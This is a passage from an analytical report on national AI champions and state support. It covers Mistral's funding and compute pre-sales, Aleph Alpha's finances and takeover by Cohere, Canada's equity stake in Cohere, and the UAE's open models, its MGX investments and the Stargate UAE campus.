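If the whole of the Scaleup Europe Fund counts as public, because the Commission created it, the total rises to between 3 and 10 percent. The estimate leaves out any shares that Bpifrance holds indirectly through its investments in private funds, some of which may own part of Mistral. The official in charge of the French state's shareholdings confirmed to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that there is no public list of those investments. Indirect holdings would have to be very large to change the estimate much.

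A stake of this size gives the state little control. ASML got about 11 percent of the company in 2025, along with a seat on the strategic committee, which ASML describes as an advisory role. Mistral said at the time that its founders together kept majority control. Any influence the French government has probably comes from its contracts and the president's goodwill.

### Is Mistral becoming a computing company?

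FW.MEDIA argues that Mistral has changed from an AI laboratory into an infrastructure company. Besides hiring researchers and buying computing time, as a laboratory does, an infrastructure company has to find land and electricity, install thousands of chips, keep them running for customers and replace them before they get too old. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner* describes Mistral as a company far behind the leaders that may find its market elsewhere.

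The company's announcements in the summer of 2026 support the charge. In July it agreed to give Microsoft access to its European chips for training and running models, as ServerNews reported in *Microsoft и Mistral обменяются моделями и ИИ-инфраструктурой в Европе* (2026). In August it started selling European Compute Units, which let customers pay for capacity before it exists. Buyers commit for around five years, with no early exit, and can spend the units on any computing service Mistral offers. Mistral wants 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by the end of 2030, but almost none of it exists yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*.

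A gigawatt of AI data centres costs tens of billions of euros, so the September round can't pay for it. Advance orders make it easier to borrow the rest. It is less clear how much they show about demand, because ASML, one of the first five companies and institutions to sign, is also a major shareholder in Mistral. Another of the five is Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution that owns about half of Bpifrance. The French state is therefore both an investor and a customer, and its order is better understood as further state backing than as evidence of market demand.

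In August Mistral also began hosting other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Kitson (2026), in *Mistral to host external models, GLM first*, gives the example of a customer who uses Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM for complex coding. Hosting GLM is awkward for a national champion, since it amounts to admitting that customers wanted something better than its own models. It doesn't weaken French sovereignty much, though, because Mistral runs GLM on its own servers and Z.ai can't switch it off. By November, Journal du Net's *OVH, Scaleway, Mistral... Comparatif des inférenceurs souverains d'IA* (2026) was comparing Mistral's hosting service with those of three other French providers, including OVH and Scaleway.

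### The company's reply

Mistral says its infrastructure serves its research. It presents frontier research as the foundation of its other businesses and says the September funding will expand that research. Kobie reported that Mensch told CNBC the aim was to train "bigger and faster models". He has also said the money would go towards data centres and computing power to rent to third parties, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion in funding*. The two statements are compatible if the same chips can be used for both training and rental. Owning chips has already helped with one model, Large 4, which Mistral trained in its own data centres.

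Mistral is right that it hasn't pivoted away from general models. Two months after it began hosting GLM-5.2, it released a model 50% larger than its predecessor, and the new model caught up with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 in coding. Lample told Franzen that still larger models would follow, and his science team has grown from three people to about 300.

But Mistral has lowered its target. In January 2025 Mensch claimed at Davos that it had built models practically at the cutting edge with a hundredth of its American rivals' computing power. In October 2026 Lample claimed that Large 4 "is at the frontier of open weight models", a comparison that leaves out every leading American model. Mistral went further in its September announcement, arguing that organisations no longer ask who can build the most powerful model and now want to use AI without giving up control. That may be true of many customers,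 but a company that no longer expected to build the most powerful model would also say it.

Mistral's record on revenue is more mixed. In April 2026 it forecast revenue of $80 million a month by the end of the year (Deutscher, 2026, *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*). That is $960 million a year, if the forecast holds. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A year of Mistral's sales at the forecast rate would cover about nine days of that spending, which is too little to finance a race with the American leaders.

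With $960 million a year, Mistral could finance models that follow the frontier. Z.ai's models are about as good as Mistral's, and its research compute cost only $216 million by Denain and Wu's count. Mistral would have to pay salaries and the cost of serving customers first, but it looks able to afford research spending of that order. The reply is therefore credible for Mistral's competition with other developers of open models.

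It is uncertain whether researchers or rental customers will get the chips when there aren't enough for both. If each of the 4,000 chips that trained Large 4 needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster draws about 8 megawatts. The capacity planned for the end of 2027 is 25 times that. Reserving a tenth of it for research would give Lample's team two and a half times the power it had for Large 4. But customers with five-year contracts will have a claim on their share, while research can be delayed. If Large 4's successor is also trained on 4,000 chips while the rental business grows many times over, FW.MEDIA will have been right that Mistral changed its trade.

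## Germany and Canada: Aleph Alpha and Cohere, from large models to services for governments and firms

Unlike Mistral so far, Germany's national champion, Aleph Alpha, has given up building large general models. In 2024 it switched to selling software that helps organisations use AI, including models from other developers. In 2026 it agreed to become part of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, and the Canadian government then promised to buy a stake in Cohere. Aleph Alpha is therefore a test of how well such a switch works and of whether a country still has a champion after a foreign company buys it.

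### Germany's answer to OpenAI

Jonas Andrulis and Samuel Weinbach founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019. The company wanted to build "the foundational technology for an era of strong AI", according to Tech.eu's *Aleph Alpha raises over $500M in Series B funding* (2023). This was effectively a frontier goal, and for several years the German press treated the company as the country's answer to OpenAI.

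Aleph Alpha designed its first language models, called Luminous, for companies and governments that wanted to trace where an answer came from and keep control of their data. The American computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) wrote in *Sovereign and trustworthy AI is at the core* (2023) that Luminous had matched the world's leading models in benchmarks while using far fewer resources. There is little reason to believe this claim, because HPE was buying shares in Aleph Alpha at the time, GPT-4 had been out for eight months, and the Epoch Capabilities Index has no score for any German model.

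### What the $500 million consisted of

In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Bosch Ventures, the AI business park Ipai and the Schwarz Group led the round. The Schwarz Group, Europe's largest retailer and the owner of the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland, later became Aleph Alpha's most important backer.

Most of the money was not investment in the usual sense. Fortune (2024) reported that the company confirmed the details only well after the announcement. By July 2024 Aleph Alpha put the total at €470 million, in three parts:

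| Part of the 2023 round | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | €110 million | 23 percent |
| Research funding | €300 million | 64 percent |
| Order commitments from investors | €60 million | 13 percent |

The research funding was a ten-year grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, which the owner of the Schwarz Group set up. According to The Decoder, a German AI news site, the grant went to Aleph Alpha Research, a separate company that belongs to a non-profit foundation and has an exclusive licence agreement with Aleph Alpha. An order commitment is a promise to buy, so it brings in money only as Aleph Alpha does the work.

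Spread evenly, the grant came to €30 million a year, while Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute alone. The equity was also small next to the roughly €0.8 billion Mistral raised in its first two rounds with Bpifrance. The $500 million headline figure therefore made Aleph Alpha look like a competitor to the American laboratories when it had the budget of a much smaller company.

Fortune noted that Aleph Alpha never disclosed a valuation, which led some to ask whether it was inflating its size. The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin* puts the company's 2023 valuation at about €2.7 billion, but that can only be an estimate.

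### What the German state gave

Public support for Aleph Alpha came mainly as contracts and endorsement. The federal digital ministry and the government of Baden-Württemberg, the company's home state, both became customers. Aleph Alpha declared in its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists that it received no public grants above €10,000 in 2025 (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). The declaration covers only that year, so earlier grants are possible.

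Germany also funded open models directly, on a small scale. The economy ministry put about €14 million into OpenGPT-X, a project led by institutes of the Fraunhofer research organisation. In November 2024 the project published Teuken-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model covering all 24 official languages of the European Union. Mistral had published a model of the same size fourteen months earlier. Teuken gave German researchers practice in training a multilingual model from scratch, but it was far too small to approach the frontier.

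### The turn to integration software

In September 2024 Aleph Alpha shifted to presenting itself as the maker of PhariaAI, an "operating system for generative AI". The software lets a ministry or a manufacturer build its own AI applications, and it works with models from other developers. Andrulis argued that a purely European language model was no longer a viable business, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*.

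The founder announced the pivot and the company changed what it sold, but it didn't stop all research. It still develops small language models for companies and government agencies, and in 2025 it released a software library that can double the speed of some models (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*).

Aleph Alpha was already in trouble when it changed direction. Fortune reported customer complaints and the departure of senior staff. The company also lacked the money to continue as before, so the change looks more like a retreat than the result of a new view of the market. Even so, Andrulis may well have been right that a company with €110 million of equity couldn't win by training ever larger models.

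The Schwarz Group's influence then grew. It held around 20 percent of the shares through Schwarz Digits, its technology arm. In August 2025 Reto Spörri, who had run Lidl's online business, joined Andrulis as co-chief executive. By October Ilhan Scheer, formerly of the consulting firm Accenture, had replaced Andrulis in that post. Aleph Alpha also cancelled a planned public strategy day because its focus was "now on execution" (Aleph Alpha, 2025). In early 2026 Andrulis told the Swiss newspaper NZZ, "I'm out," and the company cut about 50 jobs.

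A retailer did for Aleph Alpha much of what governments do for champions elsewhere. The foundation of the retailer's owner paid for research, the retail group bought shares, and one of the group's managers took over part of the running of Aleph Alpha. The German government had no comparable say because it had not invested a similar amount in the company.

### What the pivot earned

The results of the new business appear in Aleph Alpha's *Konzernbilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, the group's annual accounts:

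| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €31.0 million | €41.5 million |
| Staff costs | €13.0 million | €32.0 million |
| Purchased services | €9.8 million | €16.0 million |
| Net loss | €2.1 million | €34.1 million |
| Cash at year end | €92.8 million | €67.8 million |

Revenue grew by 34 percent, but the loss grew sixteenfold, mostly because of staff costs. The 2024 loss was also unusually small, because the company booked €9.5 million of other income that year, compared with €0.4 million in 2025. Without that income, the 2024 loss would have been about €11.6 million, and the 2025 loss would still have been three times as large.

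It is hard to tell how much of this revenue came from customers who chose PhariaAI on its merits. Investors had promised €60 million of orders in the 2023 round. If they placed all of them in 2024 and 2025, they accounted for more than four-fifths of the company's €72.5 million revenue for those years. The accounts don't break revenue down by customer, so the share may be much lower. CFi.CN's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts 2023 revenue at less than €1 million. If that figure is right, the investors' orders are a more likely explanation for the rise to €31 million in 2024 than a rush of new customers.

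The accounts are also strong evidence that Aleph Alpha had stopped building large models. In 2023 Tech.eu credited the company with the fastest commercial AI cluster in Europe, but at the end of 2025 the group's technical equipment had a book value of €4.7 million. Aleph Alpha could have rented chips or used its research partner's, but it no longer owned enough to train a large model.

### Cohere's bet on business customers

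Aidan Gomez and other former Google researchers founded Cohere in Toronto in 2019, the same year as Aleph Alpha. Cohere chose early to sell to businesses and governments instead of competing for consumers with a chatbot. Canadian technology news site BetaKit's *Cohere to acquire Germany's Aleph Alpha in sovereign AI play* describes this as a bet on smaller, customised models over "do-everything" frontier models.

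Serving governments and firms affects what a company has to build. A bank that wants AI to answer questions about its own documents needs good search software and a model it can run on its own servers at a reasonable cost. Cohere therefore sells more than its Command language models. Its Embed models turn text into lists of numbers so a computer can find passages with similar meanings, its Rerank models sort the results, and its North service gives office workers an assistant. Most of these models are far cheaper to train than a frontier language model.

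Cohere's strategy produced much more revenue than Aleph Alpha's. Cohere reached $240 million in annual recurring revenue in 2025, more than it had aimed for. That is about five times Aleph Alpha's sales, though the two figures aren't quite comparable, because recurring revenue is what current subscriptions would bring in over a year. Gomez was aiming for a profit by 2029.

*Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports Cohere's claim that its client base grew twentyfold in a year to 300. That would mean Cohere had about 15 clients a year earlier, paying an average of well over $10 million each. The figure more likely covers only some customers, such as those of one product.

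The Canadian government began to back Cohere on a large scale in 2024, when it committed C$240 million (about US$170 million) to the company's AI data centre project in Canada. This compute subsidy was worth about a third of the US$500 million that Cohere raised from investors in August 2025. In 2025 the government also signed a memorandum of understanding to use Cohere's tools across the public service.

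Few governments have described a national champion policy as plainly as Canada's. In autumn 2025 the industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said, "We will build Cohere, and we will make it a Canadian champion."

### The merger

On 24 April 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced in Berlin that they would combine. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, attended with the founders. Wildberger promised that "a global AI champion" would emerge, according to heise online's *AI Collaboration*, and his ministry planned to be an anchor customer, a large early buyer whose orders others can follow.

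Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha, though the companies called the deal a merger. Mukherjee and Ersen (2026), citing the German newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Cohere's shareholders are to receive about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent. The Financial Times put the combined company's value at around $20 billion.

Aleph Alpha's shareholders got 10 percent of the combined company, although its revenue of €41.5 million (about $48 million) was 17 percent of the two companies' total. *Aleph Alpha Joins Cohere to Challenge US Tech Giants*, from osna.fm, cites reports that the split is meant to match revenues, but the published figures don't support this. Cohere's investors evidently considered Aleph Alpha's revenue less valuable, dollar for dollar, than Cohere's. Project work for individual customers is usually less profitable than subscriptions, and Aleph Alpha's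 loss was nearly as large as its sales.

Cohere wanted access to European governments, and Aleph Alpha's public contracts were a major attraction. Gomez also mentioned Aleph Alpha's experience with small models and European languages. The Schwarz Group had several interests in the deal. It owned more than 20 percent of Aleph Alpha, it promised to invest €500 million in Cohere's next funding round, and its cloud business, STACKIT, will host Cohere's models. The group is also building a data centre in Germany for up to 100,000 AI chips, which Cohere could help fill.

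The two companies signed a binding agreement on 16 September 2026. In April they had planned a global headquarters in Toronto and a European one in Germany. By September Cohere described the combined company as having headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and a research centre in Heidelberg. Scheer is to become chief operating officer and Weinbach chief research officer, and the combined staff will exceed 1,000. The chief executive and most of the shares remain on the Toronto side, so the change in headquarters matters more for jobs and appearances than for control.

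The deal needed approval from regulators, including the German government. In September the companies expected to complete it before the end of the year, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026). *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere* (2026) reported that it was in its "final steps" on 29 October. Neither company appears to have announced the approval or completion by early December, so this section treats the merger as agreed but unfinished.

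### Failure, pivot or rescue

Aleph Alpha's accounts only partly support the claim in *Aleph Alpha & Cohere*, from the investment newsletter hightechinvesting, that the deal was a bailout. The company had €67.8 million in cash and almost no debt at the end of 2025. It had used about €25 million during the year, and at that rate its cash would have lasted more than two and a half years. The price, a tenth of a $20 billion company, was also worth $2 billion on paper, more than buyers pay for a business about to close.

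That price is somewhat doubtful, however, because no cash changed hands. Aleph Alpha's owners are to receive shares in a private company, and the value of those shares depends on a funding round that the Schwarz Group, one of those owners, had promised to lead. The group is exchanging a stake in a company with mounting losses for a stake in a much larger one. The deal is therefore better described as a rescue of the group's investment than of Aleph Alpha.

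Aleph Alpha failed as a frontier project. It set out in 2019 to build the foundations of strong AI, never showed on an independent index that it was close, and dropped the aim five years later. It then pivoted, but didn't build a business that could stand on its own. Within nineteen months it had lost its founder, cut jobs and agreed to a takeover. It also failed by the standard Gomez set in June 2025, when he ruled out a sale of Cohere and said that "acquisition is failure".

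The German government may still get secure AI for its ministries, from a larger supplier with a research centre in Heidelberg and servers in Germany. But if it wanted a German company that trains its own leading models, it no longer has a candidate, and it supported the sale even though it could have refused approval. The loss to taxpayers is probably small, since the largest sums came from private backers.

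The Decoder blames the state for acting too late, arguing that Germany and the EU ignored early calls for a European alternative to OpenAI's models and responded only after American companies had divided up the market. Lateness alone can't explain what happened, though, because Mistral started four years after Aleph Alpha, in a country whose government acted no earlier, and was within a few months of the frontier by 2024. Mistral had stronger early models and raised far more equity, and each advantage reinforced the other. Either a German subsidy in 2020 or better models might have given Aleph Alpha the same start.

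### Canada's stake

On 29 October 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, or about US$1.14 billion according to *Canada invests CAD1.6 billion in Cohere to build AI independence* (Chang, 2026). This is probably the largest equity investment the federal government has made in a single private technology company. The money will come in stages, with conditions on jobs, computing infrastructure and a Canadian headquarters.

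The stake is part of a larger funding round that could reach C$7 billion (about US$5 billion), according to *Ottawa's $1.6 billion stake in Cohere comes with a promise* (Potter, 2026). Cohere (2026) gave the same target in a release the next day. The other investors include Nvidia, the telecoms company Bell and the Schwarz Group. If the round reaches its target, the Canadian government will have supplied up to 23 percent of the money.

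It will own much less of the company than that. Trinh reports a valuation of C$36 billion. If that figure includes the new money, C$1.6 billion buys 4.4 percent of Cohere. If it doesn't, and the round reaches its target, the stake will be about 3.7 percent. Canada's share of Cohere will therefore be close to the highest estimate of Bpifrance's share of Mistral, but Canada is paying far more because it is buying late. Bpifrance bought its first shares when Mistral was worth about €2 billion.

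### The case against the stake, and the government's reply

The announcement provoked a lot of argument in Canada. *Why Canada's Cohere stake has struck a nerve* (2026), a BetaKit newsletter, reports that policy specialists questioned the size of the investment and whether the government should pick winners. Venture capitalists wanted to know which milestones Cohere must meet and what control the government gets. Technology executives and nationalists mostly welcomed the deal.

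The government doesn't deny picking a winner. "We take care of our champions," Solomon said in Berlin in April, and he has since said that Ottawa will take stakes in other companies. He argues that founders shouldn't have to leave Canada to build a company that succeeds abroad. Carney appeals to sovereignty, arguing that the more Cohere grows, the more control Canadian businesses and governments have over their data.

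Carney also presents the stake as a commercial investment on which Canadians can make money. This is the weaker part of the reply, and unlike the sovereignty argument, it can't justify a loss. If Cohere is a good investment at this price, private investors could supply the money instead of the government. If they won't supply enough, the government is paying for something they don't value, such as a Canadian headquarters, and it should say how much that is worth.

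Private investors are risking their own money, which is still some evidence about the price, but several of them gain from Cohere's growth in other ways. Nvidia sells the chips Cohere will need for its promised computing expansion, and the Schwarz Group will host Cohere's models. An investor that expects to get part of its money back as sales can afford to pay more for the shares than a taxpayer can.

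The price is high. Investors valued Cohere at about $7 billion in September 2025, and the merged company was worth a reported $20 billion seven months later, although Aleph Alpha accounted for only about $2 billion of that. Mistral's September 2026 valuation of €21 billion was about 25 times its forecast annualized revenue for the end of the year. At the same multiple, a company worth C$36 billion would need about US$1 billion a year in revenue. Cohere and Aleph Alpha together had less than US$300 million in 2025, so their revenue would have to reach about three and a half times that level in 2026 for Canada to be paying no higher a multiple than Mistral's investors.

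Public money can also crowd out private investment that would have happened anyway. Cohere clearly had access to private capital. It raised $500 million in August 2025, and the Schwarz Group promised its €500 million six months before Carney's announcement. But the planned round also grew. In September the Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, reported talks to raise $2 billion to $3 billion from the government and existing investors, and by the end of October the target was about $5 billion. This growth suggests the government wasn't simply replacing private investors, though the evidence is weak because the $5 billion was only a target.

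The effect on other Canadian companies could be more serious. The C$1.6 billion is nearly as much as the federal government recently promised to all Canadian venture capital, and three times the size of a federal growth fund with a similar purpose. Ottawa can't put the money it gives Cohere into younger companies, and Cohere will hire engineers whom those companies also want. Canada could still benefit overall if Cohere trains people who later start companies, but that takes years.

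The government's best answer to these objections is that it pays in stages and can stop if Cohere falls short. How much protection that gives depends on the milestones, which the government hasn't published in enough detail to judge.

### Did Cohere ever aim at the frontier?

For most of its history, Cohere didn't try to compete at the frontier. When it raised money in August 2025, The Star's *AI startup Cohere valued at $6.8 billion in latest fundraising* (2025) contrasted its models for businesses with the broad foundation models of OpenAI and Meta. Nick Frosst, one of its founders, said the money would let it expand abroad, branch out beyond text and keep building secure AI for businesses. He didn't mention catching up with the leaders. Cohere's Command A+ probably lags the frontier by more than a year, but Cohere chose to build smaller models, so the lag doesn't show that it tried to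 match the leaders and failed.

Cohere began to describe its goals more ambitiously in 2026. At the Montréal conference where he announced the September agreement, Gomez said, "We're creating a Canadian-German champion at the frontier on the world stage." Weinbach said yes when asked whether the combined company could be a true rival to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Canadian government expects the new money to produce "far more advanced models". Cohere has thus raised its ambitions as the public money grew, whereas Aleph Alpha and Mistral started with high ambitions and lowered them.

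Cohere also uses "frontier" more loosely, describing Embed 5, its newest search model, as part of a "frontier" family. A company can lead the world in search models while its general models trail far behind, and governments may not notice the difference when they decide what to pay for.

Cohere's budget is a better guide to what it can do. The whole US$5 billion would pay for about six weeks of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure at its latest quarterly rate. Cohere has promised to spend at least C$1.7 billion on extra computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030, or about US$300 million a year. That is more than Z.ai spent on research compute, so Cohere could close some of the gap if the money went mainly to research. But, as at Mistral, customers will need many of the same chips.

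## United Arab Emirates: state laboratories that publish their models

The government of Abu Dhabi, the richest emirate in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), pays for two AI laboratories. Unlike Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Cohere, they don't need customers to stay in business. Abu Dhabi is also rich enough to buy shares in the leading American AI companies and to host their data centres. The UAE is therefore the best case for comparing three ways a state can get advanced AI: building models, buying shares in the companies that make them, and hosting the computers they run on.

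### Falcon, from 180 billion weights to seven billion

The Technology Innovation Institute, the applied research arm of an Abu Dhabi government council, released Falcon-180B in September 2023. The institute trained the model, which has 180 billion weights, on about 3.5 trillion tokens. No larger language model was open for download at the time. The institute ranked it just behind GPT-4 and level with Google's PaLM 2. Falcon-180B trailed GPT-4 by 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a wide gap even though few models ranked between them.

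Smaller models soon caught up with Falcon-180B. In May 2024 the institute's own Falcon 2, with 11 billion parameters, scored within three points of it. Two months later Mistral Large 2, also smaller than Falcon-180B, performed about as well as GPT-4.

The institute's newest language model, Falcon-Emirati, is smaller still, with 7 billion weights. Announced in October 2026, it handles the Emirati dialect of Arabic, including its idioms and cultural references. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), a report from the state news agency, describes how researchers further trained an earlier model, Falcon-H1 Arabic, on Emirati texts, writing in standard Arabic about Emirati heritage, and synthetic data. Falcon-Emirati scored 84.83 percent on Alyah, a test of the dialect that includes figurative speech and poetry, and beat every open model in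 the comparison. The institute released a speech recogniser and a model for reading Arabic documents at the same time.

### K2 Horizon and Jais

The second laboratory is the Institute of Foundation Models, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) set up in May 2025. Its main models, called K2, are unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models. In January 2026, MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the American chip company Cerebras released K2 Think V2, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters (MBZUAI, 2026). It was the first K2 Think model to be open at every stage, from the training data onwards.

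K2 Horizon, a family of six models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion weights, followed in September 2026. The smallest can run on a watch, and the largest needs a server with several chips. MBZUAI (2026) called it the largest fully open release in AI history.

Using the rule of thumb of six operations per active weight per token, pre-training the largest model took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly twice as many as South Korea's Solar Open 2. The 32-billion-weight model took more, about 4.2 × 10²⁴, because it uses all its weights for every token and was trained on more text. The whole family took about 8.4 × 10²⁴. On Nvidia H200 chips running at a third of their peak speed, that is about 7 million chip-hours, or $11 million to $21 million at the rental prices used earlier for SK Telecom's model. If the final runs used 10 to 23 percent of all research compute, as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax,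 the programme's compute cost roughly $50 million to $200 million.

The results are respectable for that money. The technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), compares the largest model with four open rivals of the time, and it ranked first or second on ten measures. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which has twice as many weights, beat it on 14 of the 17 measures for which both have scores. The comparison also included the closed models Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, but not Anthropic's strongest models. The institute ran the tests itself, so K2 Horizon can't yet be counted as ranked on an independent index.

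MBZUAI also makes Jais, a line of Arabic models that has switched between training from scratch and adapting existing models. According to *Jais 3* (2026), the developers trained the first Jais models, with up to 30 billion weights, from scratch, adapted Meta's Llama 2 for the next series, and trained Jais 2 from scratch. Jais 3, released in November 2026, adapts all six K2 Horizon models. Natural Arabic text made up only about 19 percent of the material for the first stage of this extra training, and translated and synthetic Arabic made up about 38 percent, because the web doesn't have enough good Arabic to rely on natural text. The adaptation raised the models' average score on Arabic tests by 9 to 35 points, depending on size.

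### What "fully open" adds to open weights

People who download only a model's weights can't see what data it was trained on, how it changed during training or what went wrong. A fully open release also includes the training data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. For each model, the European Open Source AI Index has separate entries for the base model's data, the finished model's data, the weights, the training code and the documentation.

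By November, the institute had published 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories for K2 Horizon. The release was less complete at launch, when *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, the Hugging Face download page for one of the models, still listed the final checkpoint, the data and the code as forthcoming. For the later stages of training, the institute has mostly published the programs that generate the data rather than the data itself.

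The K2 Horizon report shows how checkpoints and training data can help explain a model's behavior. Before post-training, the largest model got stuck in about 13 percent of its attempts at a set of computer terminal tasks, repeatedly sending interrupt commands. The released model almost never does this, and waits when the terminal stops responding. An outsider with only the final weights could see that it waits but not find out why. The checkpoints show that the model started waiting late in training, and the data show the cause. In the earlier training data, the institute found 446 turns where the screen had not changed, and the agent waited in none of them. In the later data, it waited in 70 percent of such turns.

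The data also help anyone who wants to adapt the model. A model trained on a new language tends to forget some of what it knew, and the Jais team reduced this by mixing in some of K2 Horizon's training data. A team working from GLM or Mistral weights would have to guess at a substitute. Jais 3's developers published only samples of their new training data, so the next team to build on Jais will have less data than they had.

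Researchers and rival developers gain the most from this, because they can skip experiments that someone else has already paid for. A ministry that only wants to run a model gains almost nothing. A small country can't simply repeat the training either, because it still takes a great deal of computing power, as tbreak points out.

A company that sells access to its models rarely publishes this much, because its data and recipe keep competitors behind and a public dataset makes it easier for copyright holders to find their work in it. MBZUAI has no such sales to protect. Its model also trails the leaders, so its recipe would be worth less to a competitor than OpenAI's. Companies that sell something else can publish openly too. Nvidia, which sells chips, published several of the datasets that the institute used to train K2 Horizon.

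In return, the state wants reputation and influence. The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) quotes Eric Xing, the institute's founder and MBZUAI's president, as telling Reuters that the release should show policymakers that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive". The state has gained a reputation, and Ata's *The UAE ranked among the world's top 10 for ChatGPT adoption* reports that the World Bank praised Falcon and put the UAE in a small group of countries making progress on foundation models from scratch. The World Bank also ranked the country first for net inflow of leading AI authors and inventors, though it attributed part of that inflow to long-term residence permits, not to the models.

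### Shares in the American leaders

MGX is an investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched with G42 and the state investor Mubadala as founding partners. In July 2026 it closed its first fund at $49 billion, $4 billion above its target. According to 卜's *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, a Chinese report citing Bloomberg, this was the first time Abu Dhabi had raised outside money on such a scale, and MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year.

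The firm has backed three competitors at once:

| Company | Round in 2026 | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | $20 billion, January | Participant |
| Anthropic | $30 billion, February | Co-leader |
| OpenAI | $122 billion, March | Co-leader |
| Anthropic | $65 billion, May | Participant |

The dates come from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). MGX bought more Anthropic shares when the company went public in November. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX then had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its Anthropic stake. That is at least a hundred times the estimated cost of the K2 Horizon programme, although some of the gain may belong to outside investors. Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) says that funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part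 in another OpenAI round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

This investment has done far better than anything France or Canada has bought, but it is less useful for securing access to AI. A minority shareholder can't make Anthropic serve the Emirati government, and certainly not if the US government forbids it. Good relations with the companies may help when chips or capacity are scarce, though this is hard to measure.

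MGX also has a joint venture near Paris with Bpifrance and Mistral, another national champion. The partners now plan up to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity there, with priority access for Mistral.

### Stargate UAE and the price of chips

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the US and UAE governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 leads the project, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called the company the UAE's "national AI champion". Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42 and chairs MGX.

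The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts, as much capacity as Mistral hopes to have by the end of 2027, were due in 2026. They had not opened by mid-November, when *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026) described them as due that year.

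To get American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. The chips need export licences, so the American government can slow or stop later deliveries.

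The state has used Chinese AI to train its own models despite the promise about China. MBZUAI's institute mainly used two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, to write the examples for the last stage of K2 Horizon's training. Anyone can download open weights without a contract, so this may not breach the agreement. But K2 Horizon, which is presented as a product of national institutions, learned some of its skills from Chinese models.

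War has since become a second threat to the project. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in 2026 and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March. In April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Reuters reported in September that the first phase would go ahead with modifications, but that officials now expected to spread the rest of the campus across the country, put some facilities underground and add air defences. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

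At full size, the campus could also use up to a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). This is partly intentional, since computing gives the UAE a way to sell energy. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, described AI services as a future export.

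### Building, buying and hosting compared

| | Building | Buying | Hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main organisations | Technology Innovation Institute, MBZUAI | MGX | G42 |
| Scale | Perhaps $50 million to $200 million of compute for K2 Horizon | $49 billion fund | $30 billion for the first gigawatt |
| What the state gets | Models it can run and change, and people who can train them | Profit and contacts | Capacity at home and something to export |
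| What could end it | Nothing, for models already published | A fall in share prices | Export controls or an attack |
| Status in late 2026 | Six K2 Horizon models and Jais 3 published | About $20 billion gain on Anthropic | First 200 megawatts due |

Building models is by far the cheapest of the three and the only one that gives the state something no foreign government can take away, but it also produces the weakest models. People in the UAE seem to have noticed the difference in quality, since the World Bank ranks the country in the top ten for ChatGPT use relative to its number of internet users.

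Future models will need new chips, however. The institute trained K2 Horizon on Nvidia hardware, so in the long run its model-building depends on the same licences as the data centres do.

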